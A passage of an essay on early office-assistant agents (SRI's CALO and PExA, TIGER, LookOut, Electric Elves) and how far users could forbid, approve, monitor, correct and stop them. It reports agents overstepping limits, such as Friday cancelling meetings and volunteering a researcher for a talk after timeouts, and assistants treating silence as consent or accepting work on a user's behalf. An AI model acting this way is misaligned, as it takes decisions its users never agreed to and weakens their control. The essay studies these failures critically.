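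Reversing the default also limits the damage from rules the user did not think to write. Missing rules are tolerable when she has chosen the task, because the task narrows what the agent is likely to do. But nobody could list everything an assistant might do on its own initiative in an office, so a user who relied on prohibitions would keep having to add more. With the reversed default, a missing rule leads to a suggestion she did not need, and the worst result is often that the agent does nothing. If it does nothing, she is no worse off than without an assistant, unless she has come to rely on it to notice problems.

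A broad allowance can bring the earlier difficulties back, even when it covers tasks that few employees refuse, as the rule about the manager does. If the manager assigns a two-day report on the morning the user leaves for a conference, the assistant accepts it, and the manager stops looking for anyone else to write it. The user might have explained the problem or offered a colleague's help. The rule would be safer with an agent context that limited it to weeks when she was in the office. It also covers only acceptance, so the assistant would need further authority to start work on the report.

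The default of asking first cannot sensibly apply to every action an agent takes. Before it can suggest printing a paper, for example, the assistant must read the user's e-mail and follow what she does on her computer. She can agree to this monitoring as a whole, but she then grants more access than she could tell from any single suggestion.

#### What suggestions cost

If the assistant makes a hundred suggestions a day to avoid a few bad actions, the user may spend more time on the suggestions than she saves by delegating.

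Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, provides some evidence for this. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese et al., 2013) describes a study in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The participants thought the advice came from an experimental help system. They often took it seriously even when it was wrong, and began trying features that had nothing to do with their problem. The experts took this as confirmation that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice.

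The study examined help with software, where a suggestion describes something the user might do herself. Suggestions that need only a yes or no may be less distracting. The feedback loop is still a concern for an assistant like SRI's, because it infers the user's goals from her actions. If she opens a file only because the assistant mentioned it, the Workflow Tracker may count this as evidence that she is working on the task.

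The Lumière prototype let users set how confident it had to be before it offered help uninvited. If the user ignored the help window, it apologized briefly and disappeared, and the same advice did not return until the program's estimate of the user's most likely needs changed. Microsoft left this feature out of the Office Assistant it released in Office '97. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Office Assistant showed the results of its inferences only when the user asked for help.

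SRI's design partly addresses the objection. The Suggestion Manager has the option of doing nothing, and a user who tires of approving the same action can write advice that allows it. The sidebar also makes suggestions less disruptive but easier to miss, which matters much more when a deadline is an hour away than when the suggestion is to print a paper.

In its manual mode, LookOut could display a red check mark whenever it would have acted if the user had switched on automatic assistance, and she could point at the icon to see a summary of the intended action. This could help her decide what to allow, because after a few weeks she would know how often she agreed with LookOut's choices, without having had to answer any questions.

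### What SRI implemented

Yorke-Smith and colleagues report that SRI's desktop assistant implemented the framework for generating proactive goals and deciding what to do about them. The 2008 demonstration included the Suggestion Manager, assistance patterns and the Workflow Tracker. Visitors could give the agent guidance, correct it when it misidentified what they were doing, and accept or disregard its suggestions. Purchases were still simulated, and Bui and colleagues were still working on tracking several workflows at once.

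The developers worked out in advance which actions would be helpful and acceptable in which circumstances, based on the theory of what users want and what helps them, and wrote their conclusions into the assistance patterns. The agent could check whether a pattern's conditions held, but it did not reason with the theory or the definitions of a safe action. For example, it could not work out that moving a particular booking would disrupt a colleague's afternoon unless someone had written a condition for that.

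Jasmin Grosinger, who studies proactivity in AI systems, calls fixed rules that fire on an external trigger reactive, not proactive. She wants an agent to reason about when to act and when to refrain. The label "reactive" fits the assistance patterns fairly well, but it fits the Suggestion Manager less well, because the Suggestion Manager weighs several considerations and may deliberately do nothing.

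The fixed patterns have an advantage for a user who wants to keep control, which Grosinger's criticism leaves out. The agent can take the initiative only in ways its developers have written down, so the user could in principle review the whole list and strike out the patterns she dislikes. An agent that reasoned from a general theory of helpfulness might have noticed that Alice was a poor replacement for Dave, but it might also have made changes that nobody had thought to forbid.

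## Agents that decide for themselves when to ask

SRI's Suggestion Manager considered an action's cost and reversibility to decide whether to act or ask, but it also had to follow the user's advice. Other researchers built agents that based that decision only on their own estimate of whether the user's answer would be worth the trouble of asking, so the user did not have to write rules about when to ask.

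Myers worked on both approaches. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, a position paper she co-wrote with Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003), describes adjustable autonomy as the strategies an agent uses to choose whether it, a human user or another agent should make a decision. The paper presents two formulations, user-based and agent-based autonomy. TIGER's rules fit the user-based label, because the user chooses in advance which decisions come to her. The agent-based label fits an agent that makes this choice case by case, from its own estimates.

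Under the five o'clock rule, which treats all evening meetings alike, the assistant asks about a call at 5:05 that the user has accepted every week for a year, but doesn't ask about a meeting at seven in the morning. An agent with good estimates would ask about the morning meeting and not the call.

### The value of a question

Horvitz set out the basic calculation in 1999 for LookOut, Microsoft's scheduling assistant. Its estimate of whether the user wanted to schedule something came from a text classifier that its developers had first trained on about 1,000 messages. LookOut then compared the expected utility of acting with that of doing nothing, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. For acting, the formula is:

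EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Here p is the probability that she wants the service. The formula for doing nothing has the same form, and the two formulas give equal values at some threshold p. For example, if a wanted appointment is worth 10, an unwanted one is worth -40 and doing nothing is worth 0, LookOut should act only when p is above 0.8.

An agent can also ask the user whether to act. A needless question usually bothers her less than a needless action, but when she wants the action, asking is worth less to her than doing it. Asking therefore tends to be best when p, the probability that she wants the action, is intermediate. LookOut does nothing when p is low, acts when p is high, and asks in between.

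An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in other work, so LookOut's threshold for acting rises. The threshold falls if she is in a hurry, because failing to help her then does more harm. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, so even this form of agent-based autonomy gave them some control over how often LookOut asked.

LookOut could drop the matter when in doubt, but some decisions need an answer. Suppose a meeting is about to start, the user has not arrived, and her assistant has to tell her colleagues whether to wait. The right message is worth 10 and the wrong one costs 40. The agent is right nine times out of ten, and interrupting her with a question costs 2. These numbers are invented, but they give a definite answer:

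- Acting yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.
- Asking yields 10 − 2 = 8.

The agent should ask, and should keep asking in such cases unless it is at least 96% sure. This depends heavily on the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty for the wrong message were only 5, acting would yield 8.5 and asking would no longer be worthwhile.

### When the user does not answer

The figure of 8 for asking assumes that the user replies. Suppose instead that she misses half the questions, perhaps because she is driving, and that leaving her colleagues without a message has a value of −10. If the agent asks and waits, it gets 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 2 = −2, much worse than the 5 it would get by acting at once. If it asks and then acts on its own judgement when she doesn't reply, it gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 5.5, slightly better than acting at once.

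Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) call such a sequence a transfer-of-control strategy in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, first published in 2002. They write this one as H(5)A, meaning that the human has five minutes to decide before the agent decides for itself. A strategy can also include steps, written D, that change the team's arrangements to allow more time for a decision. In the example, the agent could tell the colleagues that the meeting will start fifteen minutes late. If the delay subtracts 1 from the value and gives the user another even chance of seeing the question, the expected value rises to 6.25.

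| What the agent does | If she always answers | If she answers half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 5 | 5 |
| Asks and waits | 8 | −2 |
| Asks, then acts if she is silent | 8 | 5.5 |
| Asks, delays the meeting if she is silent, then acts if she still has not answered | 8 | 6.25 |

The general model replaces the even chance of an answer with a probability that varies over time. Without any delays, the expected utility of a strategy is:

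EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of getting a decision at time t from whoever is then in control. Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is how much the team loses by waiting until t for it. A delay causes a fixed loss of its own but postpones the point at which waiting causes large losses.

Scerri et al. conclude from the model that an agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of having the user decide instead. In the example, whether it should do so depends on how often the agent is right. If it is right less than 60% of the time, its own decision is worth less than −10, and it would do better to leave the colleagues without a message.

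Waiting indefinitely can also be the best strategy. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the user's chance of answering stays the same, the agent faces the same choice at every moment. If the agent was right to hand her the decision, it has no reason to take it back later. Delays are most useful when her chance of answering is moderate, because extra time doesn't help if she is absent or already attentive. Scerri and colleagues also tested randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70% of cases the best strategy transferred control more than once.

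With the numbers above, asking before acting is worthwhile only if the user answers more than 40% of the time. If she answers less often, the agent should stop asking. This is awkward because a user too busy to answer questions is probably also too busy to check what the agent has done.

### Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed these strategies after a simpler method failed in their own offices. Electric Elves was a system of software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch, volunteer its user to give a talk and post her location on a web page. Friday reached her through her workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld organiser, which could carry a GPS device.

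The hardest decision Friday regularly faced was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. She could usually judge this better than Friday, but she took about five minutes on average to answer a question at her workstation and about an hour on her Palm.

The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. Whenever it faced a decision, it recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It used these records to build two decision trees, which are sets of tests learned from examples. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether to hand the decision to the user.

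When Friday handed over a decision, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday acted alone. Performance improved, but once the agents were running around the clock, they made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
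- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give, after another time limit had expired.

Friday took over when the time limit expired, whether or not it was fit to make the decision. H(5)A is a good strategy if the agent's judgement is nearly as good as the user's. But if the agent is far more likely than the user to make a mistake, or would make a more serious one, waiting five minutes only delays the mistake.

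#### The method that replaced it

The researchers replaced the decision trees with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a numerical reward. A standard algorithm finds, for each situation, the action with the highest expected total reward. Friday's model of a single meeting had about 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time left, the user's location, and any reply from her.

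The rewards depended on how disruptive rescheduling was, how long colleagues would wait, and how much the meeting was worth with and without the user. They also included a penalty for contacting her, which was larger for a phone message than for a box on her screen. In one typical policy, Friday asked her, waited, and then postponed the meeting by fifteen minutes if she had neither answered nor turned up.

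Because the algorithm looked ahead, it chose one long delay over dozens of short ones. The large penalty for a mistaken cancellation made Friday ask before cancelling. The designers also set an infinite penalty for a fourth delay, which effectively prohibited it.

Ten people in the research group used this version heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes without the user intervening. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four earlier mistakes happened again, and that the remaining errors were mostly cases of asking a few minutes too early.

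This is unusually good evidence for early work on office assistants, because the agents rescheduled real meetings for months. But the designers were among the users, and they judged whether the agents' decisions were reasonable. They also did not run the two methods side by side, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the MDP and how much from knowing which mistakes to prevent.

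Some users began arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy, because their agents tracked them and posted their whereabouts.

#### Asking less when more is at stake

In a separate test, the researchers gradually raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. The number rose at first and then fell. When the penalty was low, mistakes about her arrival did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very high, Friday could not risk a slow reply, so it again decided alone, even though its judgement was poor.

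Myers and Morley had expected people to want more control when a mistake could do serious harm. Friday might give its user less control in such a case if delay was also harmful. Even a correct calculation could be unwelcome to her, because Friday maximised the expected benefit to the whole team, and her colleagues' time could outweigh her wish to decide. By contrast, a user who writes a permission requirement does not have to show that it benefits anyone else.

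Users of Electric Elves sometimes wanted to overrule the calculation, so the researchers gave them a tool for adding constraints. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. A user could also forbid it from acting alone if she was in her office when a meeting started, because she knew she would always answer there.

Friday took these constraints into account when planning. If they ruled out every action in some situation, it avoided any earlier action that might lead there. TIGER's agents checked their permission requirements only when they were about to use a plan, so they could more easily end up in a situation where every option needed an approval they could not get.

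Scerri and colleagues combined all the users' constraints and found ten distinct ones, which eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the meeting model. No individual user was able or willing to write ten. This suggests that a scheme that relies entirely on users' rules would leave many decisions uncovered, although people might write more rules if they had no MDP to fall back on.

### Reassigning tasks in PExA

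PExA applied similar reasoning to unfinished work. Its team coordination software, Machinetta, which came from the same line of research as Electric Elves, monitored whether the user was likely to finish a task by the deadline and could reassign it to somebody else.

This decision is harder than the one about meetings because the agent often cannot tell how far the user has got. An MDP assumes the agent knows which situation it is in. Machinetta used a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent assigns a probability to each possible situation and updates them as information comes in.

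In 2007, Gupta, Varakantham and colleagues demonstrated the method in *Demonstration of Teamwork in Uncertain Domains using Hybrid BDI-POMDP Systems*, with SPARK supplying the team's plan. In their example, Karen, Ray and Ken have to hire a new employee, which involves nine small tasks. The agents measure progress on each task in steps of 20%. If Ray has not started a task, for example, the model might give him an even chance of either reaching 20% or finishing it by the next time step. The agent can wait, ask him about his progress, or reassign the task.

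If Ray does not reply, his agent loses track of his progress. It may then wait too long and miss the deadline, or move a task that he has nearly finished. Gupta and colleagues warn that an agent could repeatedly reassign the same task despite sufficient progress. In their model, progress stays with the task, so Ken can pick up where Ray stopped. In an office, some of Ray's progress would probably be in his head, and moving the task would set the work back more than the model allows for.

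POMDPs also take much longer to solve than MDPs. In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005) made two of the fastest exact methods about ten times faster. PExA used this work to avoid planning for combinations of probabilities that could never arise.

In PExA, the assistant asks its user whether she will complete a task on time. It reassigns the task if she says she can't or does not respond soon enough. PExA's developers recognised that the assistant must not reassign tasks hastily, but they thought it might have more information than she did about deadlines and about who was waiting for her work. They also wanted it to handle cases where she could not reply quickly.

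This could explain how Dave lost one of his demonstrations before the sponsor's visit. His assistant would have asked him whether he could finish, and given the task to Alice when he said no or failed to answer. The assistant asks the person doing the work, so the policy does not by itself give a say to Helen, who is responsible for the visit, or Alice, who has to give the demonstration.

### Whether silence can count as consent

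These systems respond differently when a question goes unanswered. A TIGER agent that is required to get permission keeps waiting. LookOut treats silence as a no and withdraws its offer. Friday may eventually make the decision itself, and PExA gives the task to someone else.

Scerri and colleagues criticise LookOut for not allowing for a late or missing answer. LookOut did have a time limit, but they are right that it ignored the harm a delay could do. This was reasonable for an assistant that offered to fill in an appointment, since the user could easily do that herself later. It would not work for Friday, because its silence would leave other people waiting in a meeting room.

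A user's silence counts as consent only if she knows about the question, can object, and understands that silence means yes. An agent often cannot check whether she knows about the question. If it asks by e-mail, for example, it may not be able to tell whether she has read the message. Pynadath's Friday had only the passing of five minutes to go on, which was not a good reason to think that he agreed to cancel the research meeting.

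If Dave does not answer a question about his demonstration, he may well be overloaded, and a POMDP can take that into account. He may also be ignoring messages so that he can finish the demonstration. Even if his assistant correctly infers from his silence that he will be late, it still cannot tell whether he agrees to lose the task.

A user can give real consent in advance to what her assistant does when she doesn't answer. For example, she might tell it, "If I don't answer within five minutes, tell them to start without me." This counts as consent provided she remembers the instruction, and it covers only that message, not cancelling the meeting. In the first version of Electric Elves, by contrast, the five-minute limit applied to both minor delays and cancellations.

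An agent may also be justified in acting without consent. It is unfair to keep six people waiting because nobody can reach the seventh, and most users would probably accept a decision made for that reason. Even then, the agent should do only what the situation requires. Friday could postpone a meeting instead of cancelling it, and PExA could ask Alice to help Dave before taking the task away from him. Either step would deal with the immediate problem and leave the larger decision to the person who did not answer.

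### Rules and estimates compared

The two approaches need different information from people and fail in different ways.

| | Rules the user writes | Estimates the agent makes |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The agent asks whenever it recognises that a rule applies | The best average result, if the model is accurate |
| What someone must supply | The actions and circumstances that matter to the user | The agent's accuracy, the user's chance of answering, and the costs of mistakes, delays and questions |
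| When she does not answer | The work stalls unless a rule says otherwise | The agent chooses between waiting, buying time and acting |
| Typical failure | Nobody wrote a rule for the case | One of the numbers is wrong |

Even with a guarantee about averages, an agent can act when it should ask because it overestimates its own accuracy. In the earlier example, an agent that is right 90% of the time should ask. If it believes it is right 97% of the time, it acts, and the expected value falls from 8 to 5. Because the agent doesn't ask, the user has no sign of the error until it sends a wrong message. Overcaution is easier for her to notice because the agent asks too many questions.

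A missing rule also makes the agent act without asking. But the user is more likely to find the cause, because she can read her rules, and she can then add the missing one. To correct Friday, she would have to work out which probability or reward had led to the mistake. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a typical user could not express what she knows as probabilities or rewards, which is one reason they let her write constraints.

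Their model also assumes that the user's answers are always right. If she says she will be there in fifteen minutes, Friday treats that as certain, though such estimates can be wrong. The assumption overstates the value of asking, so the model errs on the side of leaving her in control. SRI's rules do not depend on this assumption, because a permission requirement gives her the decision whether or not she will make it well.

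Estimates are most useful when circumstances vary a lot. Friday's users moved between their offices, meeting rooms and places outside the department, and no single strategy suited all of these. Choosing who would present at research meetings was more predictable. In Electric Elves, agents bid for their users in auctions to choose the presenter, and five of the seven auctions that Scerri and colleagues list ended without human intervention. The researchers later found that a fixed strategy, written in three lines of code, closed the auctions at almost the same times as the MDP.

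In the final version of Electric Elves, users could set firm limits on the decisions they cared about most and leave the rest to Friday's estimates. A firm limit has the same effect as giving an action an infinite cost, but users can set one without thinking about costs. However, it can again leave a decision waiting on an absent user. One limit forbade Friday to act alone five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other attendees whether its user was coming. If the user then failed to answer, she kept control of the decision while her colleagues waited.

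## How far users stayed in control

Electric Elves rescheduled its users' real meetings for months. SRI's assistants had shorter trials that mostly measured other things, so there is much less evidence of how far their users stayed in control.

A user's control over an agent can include forbidding an action in advance, being asked before the agent acts, seeing what it is doing, correcting it, and stopping it. A system can provide some of these without the others. For example, an assistant that asks before every purchase may still have no way for its user to cancel one approved by mistake.

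The kind of evidence for each ability also matters. A published design describes how an ability should work. A demonstration shows that the software can provide it, but only a trial can show whether people manage to use it.

### Who tried the systems

TIGER showed that agents could follow a user's rules, though its trucks and helicopters were simulated. Myers and Morley report no user study, but they wrote in 2001 that the system "already demonstrates the value of directability technology" for people managing complex groups of agents. To find out whether the rules were valuable, SRI would have needed people to write them while several emergencies were going on.

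More people used PExA, through a to-do list called Towel (Conley and Carpenter, 2006). Users could keep an item for themselves or hand it to the assistant. Sixteen people tested Towel for two weeks in September 2006, as part of a wider evaluation of CALO. They managed their own to-dos, delegated scheduling and purchasing, and ran many tasks that the assistant had newly learned. Conley and Carpenter wrote before the final interviews, so they report only preliminary comments. Several other people used Towel for months, but as an ordinary to-do list.

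PExA's developers also mention a week-long evaluation in which 15 people used early prototypes. This was probably separate from the September trial, which differed in length and number of users. But it could have been part of that trial, since CALO's annual test included a week of data collection.

The version of PExA that SRI delivered in 2006 only simulated purchases, so users had little reason to forbid a purchase or to hurry to stop one.

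#### The annual CALO Test

CALO's most systematic measurements came from this annual test. Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, explain how it worked for PTIME, the part of PExA that managed the user's calendar:

1. An independent evaluator wrote templates for questions, about 60 of them on time management. One template asked CALO to rank several possible times for a meeting, given everyone's schedules and locations.
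2. Participants used CALO for a week while it collected data.
3. The evaluator chose some of the templates and filled in each one with three cases from that week. PTIME had nine templates to answer in the project's second year and two more in the third.
4. Two versions of CALO answered the questions, one with what it had learned and one without. The evaluator scored each answer from 0 to 4.

The difference between the two versions was meant to measure learning, the project's main aim. It is a poor measure of user control, because an assistant could rank the times perfectly and then book the best one without asking anyone.

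Some of the scores were also poor measures of learning. A ranking uncorrelated with the correct one still earned 2 points out of 4. On a question with two possible answers, a version that always gave the same answer had a three in eight chance of being right in exactly two of the three cases and so scoring 67%, more than the target for the version that had learned.

Participants did their regular work during the week, but in a dedicated location away from their usual desks. They were asked to schedule and attend a certain number of meetings, and they knew that the software might have bugs. For legal reasons, they all came from the researchers' own institution. They probably watched the assistant more closely than a busy office worker would, so even a direct measure of control might have been too high.

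| Ability | Designed | Demonstrated | Reported from trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid in advance | Permission requirements and strategy preferences | TIGER's simulated vehicles followed both | No result |
| Be asked | Permission and consultation requirements, and fixed questions in PExA's plans | TIGER asked for permission, and PTIME offered a choice of schedules | Users had little patience with bad suggestions |
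| See what is happening | Adjustable reports, and explanations on request | TIGER sent the reports, and Towel had buttons for questions | Too many messages, a confusing shared window and a misleading activity indicator |
| Correct | New rules during a task, and typed changes to procedures | TIGER and PExA accepted these | Users could change procedures without knowing how PExA represented them |
| Stop | Procedures for cancelling and suspending tasks | TIGER's vehicles could drop tasks on their own initiative | No result, since Towel had no cancel button in 2006 |

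### Forbidding and being asked

TIGER and PExA both accepted permission requirements, but Conley and Carpenter do not mention any of their sixteen users writing one. Their account is therefore evidence that people delegated tasks to the assistant, but not that they directed it.

PTIME handled restrictions more loosely. A user could type a request such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim" (Yorke-Smith 2018, *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*). PTIME treated the time, place and participants as soft constraints, so if nobody was free on Tuesday afternoon, it could propose Wednesday or leave Kim out. A user who meant "only on Tuesday" had no guarantee that PTIME would keep to that day.

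PTIME typically displayed ten possible schedules and let the user choose one. If a schedule broke one of her requirements, such as by overlapping with a coffee appointment, a warning sign marked the problem. PTIME did not reliably rule out bad times, but the user could decline any she noticed.

In *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2005) expected PTIME to earn its user's trust and need less routine interaction with her if it reliably learned her preferences. PExA's developers hoped she would eventually let the assistant decide whether to accept a meeting and how much to tell other people when negotiating a time.

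This was a prediction, and the little evidence available on the early stages is discouraging. In informal studies, users had little tolerance for bad suggestions, which PTIME was most likely to make before it had learned much. The developers responded by letting users state general preferences at the start. A week-long trial can reveal this impatience, but it is too short to show whether people hand over more decisions after a year or whether they should.

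Later work on the calendar assistant addressed related questions. In *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant*, Weber and Yorke-Smith (2009) studied which kinds of help people wanted, how they scheduled their time and how they liked to receive reminders. The findings give some idea of what people would delegate, but not of whether they would notice the assistant's mistakes. In *PTIME*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2011) describe an agent that learns preferences unobtrusively and lets its user express her requirements flexibly. Unobtrusive learning spares her from answering questions, but she may not know what the agent has concluded about her.

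Users also need a say when a request comes from someone else. In 2006, one person's assistant could ask another person's assistant to commit that person to a meeting. Conley and Carpenter were planning to treat such requests as delegated tasks, so that Towel could let the user decide whether to accept. They were also planning to use adjustable autonomy to control how often Towel interrupted the user.

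SRI's researchers were also testing a feature that could accept or reject colleagues' tasks on the user's behalf. It learned from factors such as her workload, the type of task and her position relative to the person delegating it. The feature would spare her interruptions at busy times, but predicting that she would accept a task is not the same as having her agreement. If she usually accepts work from her manager because refusing is awkward, the assistant may learn to accept more of it for her.

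### Seeing what the agent is doing

TIGER's agents could report the results of a task, such as what a town needed; the state of the world, such as damage to a bridge; and the progress of a task, including any failure. The user could have reports sent at regular intervals or when particular events occurred. Myers and Morley expected her to want detailed reports at first. In a crisis, she might prefer immediate news about a few activities and summaries of the rest, since she would already know the general situation.

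None of these reports would show that an agent had overridden one of the user's preferences, so she would have to infer this from its behaviour. She is most likely to cut back on reports when she is busy, and she would then have fewer chances to notice an override.

PExA's developers first put all the assistant's conversations in one window, which confused test users when several tasks came up in the same dialogue. A user discussing a hotel and a laptop in the same place may approve the wrong one. Towel gave each task its own chat window. This was particularly useful for long tasks, because the assistant might ask a question days or weeks after the user delegated the work.

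Towel's main list also showed who was doing each task. The user's tasks had a checkbox, the assistant's had a "C" for CALO, and a colleague's had that person's icon.

In the earlier dialogues, the assistant also sent status updates so often that it kept interrupting people. Conley and Carpenter therefore gave each active message a button that let users ask, "what are you doing right now?" A second button let them ask "why?", and the assistant answered from SPARK's records of its goals, procedures and decisions.

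In an example from PExA's developers, a user asks why an equipment purchase is still waiting for approval. The assistant replies that she told it to always get two approvals for purchases above $2,500. This explanation is helpful even if the purchase is going well, because it reminds her of a rule she may have forgotten she wrote.

Conley and Carpenter hoped that the buttons would improve users' trust in the assistant. But users can trust an assistant more without having more control over it, for example if they stop checking its work because an explanation sounds plausible. The buttons also help only users who think to press them. Frequent status messages are annoying, but they can reveal a mistake that a user had no reason to ask about. It might be better to send messages only about changes that affect the user's rules or money, or other people, and let the user press the buttons to find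 out about the rest.

#### The thought balloon

Towel displayed an animated thought balloon when the assistant was going to send more messages about a task. Users liked it at first, but they began to rely on it to tell whether CALO had crashed, because many of them were developers or testers running unstable versions. Towel sometimes failed to detect a crash and left the balloon on the screen, which made them more frustrated.

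The balloon also didn't show when the next message would arrive, which could be in seconds, minutes or much longer. Conley and Carpenter blamed the comparison with instant messaging. A person who is typing or has left the computer gives signs that a reply is coming or will take a while, but an agent gives no such signs. They began showing an estimate of how long the whole task would take, and hoped later to predict when the next message would arrive.

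Even with an estimate, a crashed assistant looks as inactive as one waiting for a colleague's reply. The user should act only if the assistant has crashed. A record of the last completed step, with the time and what the assistant was waiting for, would help her tell the difference.

### Correcting the agent

Besides adding rules, a PExA user could change a procedure by typing a short instruction. A tool called Tailor looked for the steps the instruction might refer to, simulated possible changes to check their effects on the rest of the plan, and asked the user to confirm one of the most promising changes.

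In tests, people could add steps, change conditions and reorder steps without knowing how PExA represented its procedures. This is the clearest positive result for any of the five abilities, but it covers only making changes. In daily work, users would first have to notice that something was wrong and trace it to a particular procedure.

Conley and Carpenter wanted to make that easier by having the assistant offer to remove or modify a condition whenever it explained that the condition was holding up a task. In the equipment example, it would offer to change the rule about two approvals just when the user was impatient for the purchase. If she accepted, she might remove a safeguard from every later purchase as well. Letting her skip a condition once, without deleting it, would reduce this danger.

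PTIME learned a user's preferences by comparing the schedule she selected with those she had passed over, so it needed no explicit corrections or other effort from her. But what it learned could be hard to undo. If she chose several early meetings to suit a visitor from abroad, PTIME might infer that she liked early meetings, and she would have no written rule to delete.

### Stopping the agent

TIGER's agents could drop their own tasks, but Myers and Morley describe no command that let the user halt a vehicle directly. In September 2006, Towel's tasks had no "pause" or "cancel" button. Conley and Carpenter wanted to add one to each task, but PExA's Task Manager first needed more robust ways to cancel tasks.

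Closing the chat window hid the conversation but preserved its state. Conley and Carpenter expected people to close windows while the assistant worked on long tasks, so a user could not end a task, such as a purchase, by closing its window.

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007), in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, explain why building a cancel command takes more than making the assistant stop. In their example, Alice, a CALO user, is writing a conference paper. Her assistant has reserved an internal number for the paper and asked her manager to clear it for publication. Alice then finds that she cannot attend the conference and tells the assistant to cancel the task. If the assistant only stops work, the number stays reserved and her manager may waste time reviewing a paper that won't be submitted.

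Thangarajah and colleagues give each plan an optional clean-up procedure, which they call an abort-method. To cancel a task, the agent does the following:

1. It cancels any sub-tasks that are still under way, starting with the lowest. In the example, this means withdrawing the request to Alice's manager.
2. Once a plan has no active sub-tasks, it runs that plan's own clean-up procedure. Here it tells the registry that the paper number is obsolete.
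3. It drops the task and does not try another plan for it.

The last step distinguishes cancelling a task from failing at it. When a plan fails, the task still needs doing, so a BDI agent will often try another way. An agent that treated Alice's cancellation as a failure might try to submit her paper another way. Similarly, a truck that is not allowed to abandon a survey might transfer it instead.

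The method relies on developers to write suitable clean-up procedures and assumes these never fail. If one fails, the agent just stops running it. Alice might then believe that everything was cancelled while her manager was still reading the paper. The agent should at least tell her what it could not clean up, but the published method does not include this.

If a user sees her assistant sending confidential files to the wrong client, a pause would suit her better than an orderly cancellation. She wants the assistant to do nothing more until she has thought about it, and cancelling in an orderly way involves further actions to clean up, such as sending more e-mails. In *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2008) investigated how an agent could suspend tasks and reconsider them. Yorke-Smith, Harland and colleagues later combined suspending, resuming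 and aborting in a single formal account and demonstrated it on a document workflow.

This work sets out what an agent should do after it is told to stop. The 2007 paper describes SPARK's abort handling as future work, so PExA's users could delegate long tasks before its developers had settled how to cancel them. A user in that position depends much more on the questions the assistant asks before it acts.

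### Whether evaluation was too difficult

PExA's developers acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively evaluated the whole system, and gave three reasons. Researchers have to study the person and the software together, which is slow and expensive. An office assistant also does too many different things for a test of one function to represent the whole. And people disagree about what counts as a good result, such as what makes a visit well planned.

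These are good reasons for not measuring how helpful PExA was, but they are less convincing for control, because some questions about control have clear answers. For example, if a rule requires permission for meetings after five, researchers can check whether the assistant asks before booking one. They could give it a hundred scheduling requests, some of them covered by a rule, and count how often it failed to ask when it should have. SPARK already recorded the agent's tasks, procedures and decisions, so much of the necessary data was available.

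Cost did not prevent ambitious testing of other abilities. The CALO Test had an independent evaluator, dozens of question templates and monitors from the project's sponsor. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a method in 2006 for testing RADAR, an e-mail assistant, with human users. SRI chose to concentrate on learning, which made sense in a programme about learning assistants.

Yorke-Smith concedes that CALO's evaluation paid too little attention to usefulness and usability. Most of the researchers had trained to run controlled experiments, and at the start they did not realise how robust and usable the software would have to be. He argues that researchers need to test a system in ordinary use when they cannot reproduce the influences on people's behaviour in a laboratory, though this adds considerably to the cost of development. One part of a system could also spoil the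 evaluation of another. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* reports that PTIME sometimes responded slowly because other components used so much memory.

The argument about cost is strongest for questions that depend on a user's habits. Researchers would have to observe months of real work to learn whether she remembers her rules, reads the assistant's explanations, or starts approving requests without thinking. Testing whether she can stop a task is much cheaper. Researchers could have the assistant make an obvious mistake in a simulated purchase, then measure how long she takes to notice it, how long the assistant takes to stop, and what it does before stopping.

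## Permission and approval in current AI agents

SRI's assistants had a few dozen test users. Later agents have far more, and since early 2026 their developers have published figures on how users answer approval prompts, which ask them to allow or refuse a specific action.

These agents run on large language models. The model acts by producing a tool call, a structured request to run a program with specific arguments, such as a calendar tool with a title, start time and end time. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result, and the model then produces its next call. The model has no plan library to search, so it works out a course of action as it goes.

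### Rules and modes in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands on the user's computer. It can also reach services such as calendars through add-on tools called connectors. The user controls it with three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes it request the user's approval first, and a deny rule blocks the tool.

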